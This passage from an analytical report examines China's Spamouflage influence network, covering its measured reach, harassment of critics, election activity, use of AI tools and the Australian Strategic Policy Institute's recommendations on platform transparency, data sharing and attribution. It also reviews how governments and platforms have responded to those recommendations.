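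Researchers can measure the effect of some campaigns on conversation. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Warren and Linvill about Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before, so the researchers could count the posts about him that included it. Across 11 stories, the word appeared in an average of about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy on X, formerly Twitter, in the week after the story came out. This shows that propaganda can change what people talk about even if it persuades nobody. But the figure cannot be applied to Spamouflage, because Storm-1516 spreads its stories through influencers whom receptive communities already follow,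 and Spamouflage has mostly lacked such help.

### Silencing critics

Harassment can affect its victim even if nobody else sees the messages. In 2022, Spamouflage accounts began abusing women of Asian descent in Western countries who work on China, including journalists at The New Yorker, The Economist and The New York Times. The accounts called the women liars and traitors to their homeland. Some existed only to harass one woman. ASPI found that the campaign had intensified by November.

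Zhang and colleagues wrote that many of the women had since "reduced their online presence or written about the distressing psychological impact". They did not say how many had done each, and those who wrote about the abuse had not been silenced. But when a journalist posts less because of abuse, the operators have got what they wanted, which is a more concrete result than any recorded for their attempts at persuasion.

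Linvill similarly said in October 2026 that the network had been more effective at suppressing information than at influencing American politics, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). The attacks on the diaspora have continued. OpenAI found operators in China trying to generate insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks. Graphika's *Same Schmitz, Different Day* notes that the Guardian, citing Graphika, reported a coordinated effort targeting Hong Kong exiles in Britain.

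### American elections, 2020 to 2026

ASPI's most serious claim about American politics was that Spamouflage had tried to incite physical violence before "the 2020 Capitol riot", which in fact took place on 6 January 2021. The Cardiff study in Appendix 2 fits this description, but its findings are more limited. Cardiff's researchers found about 500 Twitter accounts that attacked both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, often in machine-translated English. Before the riot, these accounts amplified other people's calls for violence, which is different from originating them.

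The appendix also describes these accounts only as "China-linked", while ASPI's main text attributes them to Spamouflage. Spamouflage probably did not run them, partly because Graphika later found that the network had rarely mentioned US elections directly in 2020, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024). The Cardiff accounts worked in small, separate cells, apparently to avoid detection, and reached what the appendix calls a wide audience. They may be the best example of a sophisticated Chinese operation in the list.

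Before the 2022 midterm elections, the research company Alethea found 165 Spamouflage accounts posting divisive political content on Twitter, which drew very little engagement. On 26 October, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six networks that had targeted the midterms. The Election Integrity Partnership, a research project started at Stanford University, published an analysis of them on 1 November. According to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the six networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84 per cent) received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

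DiResta helped run the partnership and is defending its work, but these figures are the most complete measure of engagement in any of the American cases. The figures cover six networks, of which Twitter had linked three to China and three to Iran, although ASPI's appendix lists all six as having "links to China". DiResta says one of the Iranian networks achieved some pickup.

By 2024, Spamouflage was making more effort to pass as American. Graphika identified a fake news outlet, 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok, with the accounts claiming to belong to Americans or US-focused activists. They criticised candidates, questioned the electoral process and posted about gun control and the war between Israel and Hamas. DFRLab's *Trends in China’s US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) relates this impersonation to guidance from China's Central Propaganda Department to suit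 propaganda to local audiences. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that accounts resembling Spamouflage also spread conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Trump that July.

The disguises were still clumsy. A persona called Harlan claimed to be 29, then a few months later said he was 31 and from Florida, Fortune (2024) reported. But one TikTok video received 1.5 million views before its removal, according to Michigan Public (2024). That is the largest audience in any of these election cases. The view count doesn't show who watched or whether anyone changed their mind, and this was one video from a network that Graphika found on more than 40 platforms. But it does show that a recommendation algorithm can occasionally give such an account a large audience.

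Four days before the November 2026 midterms, Graphika reported that Spamouflage was using much the same methods on X. One account, which appeared to have replaced another that had been removed, attacked Democratic leaders over the 2025 government shutdown. Four more accounts amplified personas posing as Trump supporters. Another, with over 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but had begun posting pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked or bought the account, and many of its followers may have followed it for the cultural posts.

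ABC News gave no engagement totals for these accounts. The Chinese Embassy denied ever having interfered in US elections. Linvill told the ABC reporter that there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". A day before the vote, Cook (2026), in *How China Might Target US Midterms*, also wrote that no research showed Chinese propaganda playing a pivotal role.

Cook was concerned about places where researchers see less. The Chinese messaging app WeChat has an estimated 1.5 million users in the United States, and misinformation circulates there in private groups of family and friends. American developers are also building on Chinese AI models whose output repeats Beijing's positions on human rights. However, in one test of seven models on 20 election questions, the two Chinese models' answers did not differ sharply from those of the American models. A campaign against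 a particular member of Congress would also need to sway far fewer voters than a national one, and Cook thinks Beijing is more likely to try to unseat known critics.

### What AI has changed

Appendix 2 first mentions AI-generated profile photos in August 2020. These made it easier to invent a person, but Warren and colleagues found that most of the network's accounts still used cartoons or photographs of real people. In 2023 ASPI expected a larger change from language models, which it thought were "likely" to let the Communist Party expand its covert operations and produce more persuasive propaganda. The prediction about expansion has held up better than the one about persuasiveness.

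Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, give the fullest view of how a Chinese company planned to use AI. The New York Times reported on them in August 2025, and Ohlberg compared them with company websites and government purchasing records. Chinese authorities already bought software that assigns tasks to human commentators, gives them talking points and tracks their posts. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that would themselves generate and spread comments, reposts and likes. AI may help operations abroad most by writing in foreign languages, since Chinese companies have few staff who can do this well.

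The documents also show that GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. Each persona posts from a single device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone. This makes coordination harder to detect, but the extra work for each account offsets some of the labor saved by automated writing. Researchers who examined the accounts in the company's files thought the accounts were at an early stage, and Ohlberg concluded that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing.

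Established networks have meanwhile adopted AI for routine production. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) drew on three recent elections and found that generative AI makes it easier for state-linked groups to produce large amounts of bilingual content for local audiences. Spamouflage used generative AI to target the Tibetan government-in-exile's elections, according to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026). Penpa Tsering, the exile leader and a critic of Beijing, still won a second term, but his win alone doesn't show whether the posts reduced his vote.

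A campaign about American data centres is the best recent test of whether this material persuades anyone. In June 2026, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT users, probably at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They asked in Chinese for English comments and comic strips that blamed AI for rising electricity bills, and for code to automate social media logins. They also had ChatGPT polish work reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and avoid detection. A second group produced posts against American tariffs and technology policy.

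OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads, because it had stayed on one platform and found no wider audience. Most posts received little or no engagement. OpenAI had reasons to publicise the threat, since it depends on data centres and was a target of the second group's wider network. This makes its low estimate of the impact more believable.

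Two months later X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Linvill searched for the 200 and found at least 59. They had published 90 posts over a few days in January and received no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. DiResta thought that this looked partly like the network OpenAI had described, and pointed out that many Americans already had genuine worries about their electricity bills. X did not disclose how much engagement the 200 accounts had received, or what the rest of the 200,000 had been doing.

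## What did the report recommend, and what has been done?

ASPI addressed two of its seven recommendations to social media companies. It wanted them to stop suspicious accounts from seeing engagement figures and to share more data about the infrastructure behind influence operations. It urged governments to name those responsible for operations, share more intelligence with allies, fund research, including a hybrid threats centre for the Indo-Pacific, describe the platforms as critical infrastructure, and consider requiring them to disclose state-backed operations.

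### Hiding engagement figures

Chinese government purchasing documents led ASPI to suspect that officials judge online propaganda partly by followers, likes and similar figures. It therefore proposed that platforms withhold these analytics from suspicious accounts that break their rules, so the operators cannot tell what works.

Its main example was Hangzhoufeel, a set of accounts promoting the city of Hangzhou. The propaganda department of the city's Communist Party committee invited companies to bid for a contract to add 800,000 followers across Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and one other platform within a year. By January 2023 the Twitter account had just under 110,000 followers. Zhang and colleagues plotted the latest 75,000 by the age of their accounts. They found an influx in 2021 of accounts that mostly dated from before 2019 and mostly posted spam. New followers usually have newer accounts,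 so someone may have bought these from a commercial spam network.

Buying followers would have helped a contractor meet the target while making it harder for the department to see which posts real people liked. But Hangzhoufeel was a public promotional account, not a covert persona. The example also exposes a problem with the recommendation, because if inflated figures already mislead the client, a platform might disrupt the work more by leaving the figures visible.

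Other agencies may not depend on engagement. The US Department of Justice alleges that the 912 group, the police task force in Beijing, tracked its officers' performance and rewarded them for evading detection. Hiding likes would not take away that reward. It might help the officers, because they would learn from the sudden loss of analytics that the platform suspected an account.

Operators could also measure results by looking up a post's public like count from a second account, counting the replies, or searching a hashtag to see whether their posts had crowded out a critic's. Hiding the figures from everyone would stop only the first of these. The measure would probably hinder attempts at persuasion more than harassment, through which Spamouflage has done its clearest harm.

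It is also unclear why a platform should leave an account online after catching it breaking the rules. Leaving it up could make sense during an investigation, but a genuine user who was wrongly suspected would lose access to their own data.

To counter open propaganda, ASPI suggested that platforms hide the engagement figures of public accounts affiliated with China, North Korea and Iran until those countries let their own citizens use the platforms. Readers would then judge the posts by their content rather than their apparent popularity. ASPI cited an Instagram trial of a similar policy that had relieved pressure on some young people, but that result is poor evidence of how a propaganda department would react.

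### Comparing data without exchanging it

Spamouflage has used dozens of platforms, and each company sees only its own sign-in records. ASPI proposed that companies compare hashes of the email and IP addresses of known fake accounts. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, but the address can't be calculated directly from the string. If two companies find a string in common, they know that the same address is on both their lists, without having exchanged the addresses themselves.

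This method is weak because there are few enough IP addresses to try them all. IPv4, the older and still common standard, allows about 4.3 billion. Anyone who receives a plain hashed list can hash every possible address and look for matches, which takes seconds on a modern graphics card that computes billions of common hashes per second. Email addresses are harder to list completely, but an attacker can try the many that have leaked in data breaches. The companies could add a secret key to the calculation to keep outsiders from doing this, but the companies themselves could still do it.

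Private set intersection is safer. In one common version, each company encrypts its hashed list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which encrypts it again with its own key. The order of encryption makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same doubly encrypted value. The companies learn which entries match, but neither can test all 4.3 billion addresses by itself because it lacks the other's key. A dishonest company could still fill its list with guesses, so the two would need to limit the lists' size.

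A match would still only be a reason to investigate, because many unrelated people can share an IP address. The Tor address in ASPI's appendix on APT41 is an example. Operators can also avoid matches by using a new email address for each platform.

ASPI also wanted platforms to work with cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft to take down the servers, private networks and hijacked devices that disguise where operators are. Replacing these at scale is expensive, while new accounts and email addresses are often free. ASPI thought researchers should focus less on what fake accounts post and more on this infrastructure, which would require much more data from the platforms.

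### Critical infrastructure and mandatory disclosure

ASPI recommended that governments start by describing social media platforms as critical infrastructure in speeches and policy documents. It argued that citizens depend on the platforms for information, and that governments would be warning foreign states to expect a proportionate response to interference, as they would after an attack on a power grid. If voluntary codes failed, governments could regulate the platforms under laws such as Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act.

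ASPI acknowledged that platforms might be less critical than electricity or telecommunications. The comparison is also weak because it is much harder to show that fake accounts have damaged public debate than to show that a power station has stopped working. It is unclear what would be a proportionate response to thousands of posts that almost nobody read.

ASPI also asked governments to consider requiring platforms to disclose suspected state-backed operations. Officials and companies would first have to agree on what counts as a sign of such an operation and when a company must report it. ASPI accepted that the companies would need larger investigation teams and suggested capped tax deductions to help pay for them.

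ASPI also thought that social media fell into a gap between foreign interference law and telecommunications law. Australia could classify platforms as "service providers" and let investigators obtain metadata on inauthentic accounts, such as when and where someone signed in. ASPI noted that Australia could already request data from American companies through an agreement under the CLOUD Act, the law that the Honey Badger accounts had attacked.

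Officials could use such powers to identify dissidents or political opponents. Investigators may also need the metadata to tell whether an account is fake, so they would sometimes unmask genuine people who post anonymously. ASPI said that, at a minimum, authorities should get access to the metadata only when it is "both necessary and proportionate", and that independent bodies should strictly oversee its use to prevent political misuse. It didn't say whether a judge would have to approve each request beforehand, which would protect users better than a review afterwards.

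### Australia's inquiry and legislation

An Australian Senate committee was already investigating foreign interference through social media. ASPI urged it to recommend mandatory disclosure, according to *Chapter 5* of the committee's August 2023 final report. The first of the committee's 17 recommendations was to fine platforms that failed to disclose foreign interference and takedowns of coordinated fake accounts, or that shut out independent researchers. The minister could ban repeat offenders as a last resort.

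This closely matches ASPI's proposal, but many other witnesses had also asked for tougher regulation, so the match doesn't show that ASPI persuaded the committee. The Parliament of Australia's guide, *Final report of the Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media*, pointed out that the committee didn't explain what legal authority would enforce the rules.

The Australian Government (2024) replied ten months later. These were its answers to the recommendations closest to ASPI's:

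| Senate committee's recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Enforceable transparency rules for platforms | Supported in principle |
| Sanctions for online interference, and a trusted process for public attribution | Noted |
| Review of the 2018 foreign interference law | Noted |
| Security clearances for platform staff, so that they can receive threat intelligence | Supported in principle, but without a new vetting programme |
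| Support for independent research | Supported |
| Digital literacy and infrastructure in developing Indo-Pacific countries | Supported |

Noting a recommendation does not commit a government to act on it. In *Govt rejects foreign interference regime for social media*, Brookes interpreted the government's whole response as a refusal to introduce the committee's rules. The government's support for transparency depended on a separate misinformation bill, which had not yet passed.

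That bill covered false content likely to cause serious harm, whoever posted it. When the first draft appeared in 2023, ASPI complained that its definitions left companies to decide what to take down. Meta warned of possible abuse and of a chilling effect on legitimate political speech. The communications minister abandoned the revised version in an Australian Government statement titled *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*. According to the statement, the bill would have made platforms publish risk assessments, act against bots and fake accounts, and give independent researchers access to data.

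The bill had passed the lower house but lacked support in the Senate. According to ABC News' *Australia withdraws a misinformation bill after critics compare it to censorship*, the opposition called it censorship. In the Parliamentary Library's digest, Fraser and Murphy (2024) thought it unclear whether the bill was compatible with Australia's obligations on freedom of expression.

Most of these objections concerned who would decide what was false. A law that only required platforms to disclose the state-backed networks they had found would avoid much of that problem. The government instead put disclosure in a bill about false content, which was far more controversial.

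The bill's failure left Australia with only a voluntary industry code on misinformation and disinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). DIGI (2025), the industry association that runs the code, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the signatories, but not WeChat or X, where ASPI had found most of the Honey Badger posts.

On 25 November 2026 the Australian parliament passed a stronger law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It takes effect in a year and allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue (Reuters, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). Platforms must assess risks every year and protect users from threats of violence and other serious harm (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). This could help people whom Spamouflage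 threatens. But Smalley lists no duty to disclose foreign operations, and UTS (2026) saw little sign in the September draft that the law would cover risks to democracy or elections.

### What platforms disclose

Platforms were disclosing Chinese influence operations less regularly by the time ASPI made its recommendations. In July 2023, Zhang and Cave (2023) wrote in *China's cyber interference narrows in on Australian politics and policy* that Twitter had last disclosed Chinese activity in October 2022, Google in January 2023 and Meta in May. TikTok and WeChat had never done so. Twitter had also closed academic researchers' access to its data, and its programme for sharing material with outside researchers, including ASPI, had stalled because nearly all the programme's staff had left. ASPI therefore stood to benefit from restored access, although its complaint was accurate and other researchers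 shared it.

Since then, Meta and OpenAI have published further findings about Chinese operations, and in May 2024 TikTok reported a network operating from China. But in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and opened its replacement to a narrower group. X published so little about the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it announced in 2026 that outsiders could check only a small part of X's claim.

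The European Union has come closest to compulsory transparency. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and give researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Platforms also report under a voluntary code on disinformation, which the Commission has recognised under the Act. In March 2026 they published their first reports since that recognition (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026). EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, objected that counts of deleted posts and banned accounts do not show whether disinformation has lost reach or influence. An Australian disclosure law could have the same defect if it required only such counts.

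### Allies, research and the American closures

ASPI argued that allies could share intelligence on influence operations fairly easily because much of the evidence is public. It also wanted governments or security companies to train partners to verify information and recognise false technical claims.

The report proposed a research centre to study hybrid threats, which combine methods such as disinformation, hacking and economic pressure but stop short of open war. The centre would be modelled on a European one in Finland, but with a more decentralised structure to win support from Southeast Asian and Pacific countries. The Quad countries would make long-term commitments to it, and technology companies would provide technical help. Researchers could practise attack and defence in "influence operation ranges", controlled environments like those used in cybersecurity training. As a research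 institute in the region, ASPI might have benefited from funding for the centre, but a shared centre could also help countries that cannot afford their own investigators.

The Australian Government's 2024 response listed training for journalists, support for independent media and help for government agencies in the region. These programmes overlap with what ASPI wanted, but they do not include the joint research centre it proposed.

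The United States has instead closed or moved to cut government offices that work on foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had funded ASPI's study, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its authority. A smaller office took over some of its work until Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that too in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force that February. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

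Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending public money to silence Americans, which its former officials denied. The closures left allies with fewer American offices to exchange information with. They also went against two of ASPI's recommendations, though the US government had funded the recommendations.

### Does naming the operators deter them?

ASPI wanted leaders and diplomats to "name and shame" the states, agencies and companies behind covert operations. They would need verifiable evidence to convince other countries, which might mean declassifying intelligence. Japan's government, for example, could use its social media accounts to expose the people spreading false stories about its bases in Okinawa. The Strategist cited the US complaint against the 34 police officers as an example of attribution that could help deter such operations.

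There is little sign that naming the network's operators reduced its activity. Three months after prosecutors unsealed the complaint, Zhang and Cave described a campaign on several platforms by accounts that they considered a new version of the police-linked network, including more than 70 new accounts impersonating ASPI on Twitter. Graphika was still finding Spamouflage accounts in late 2026. The network might have been even more active if nobody had named its operators, but the charges have little effect on the officers as long as they stay in China. The officers may also learn from being exposed how to hide better.

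Hacking is a more hopeful precedent. The United States charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 with stealing commercial secrets, and in September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support such theft. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had declined since the middle of 2014. But the United States had also threatened sanctions, and China was reorganising its military at the time, so the decline is weak evidence that naming those responsible works on its own.

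Sanctions would at least penalise those named as responsible. In July 2023, the European Union sanctioned Russians it accused of running an online manipulation campaign. The Australian Government said only that its existing sanctions "may be applicable", depending on the incident.

ASPI also valued attribution because it helps targets understand who is attacking them. Targets also need to know where to report an attack, and ASPI told the Senate inquiry that confusion over which Australian agency was responsible discouraged victims from reporting. Peter Murphy, who belongs to a group supporting democracy in Iran, said the federal police had referred him to the New South Wales police, who referred him back. The Australian Federal Police told the same inquiry that nobody had yet faced charges under the 2018 law for foreign interference through social media. The force's biggest difficulty was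 proving that a foreign state was involved.
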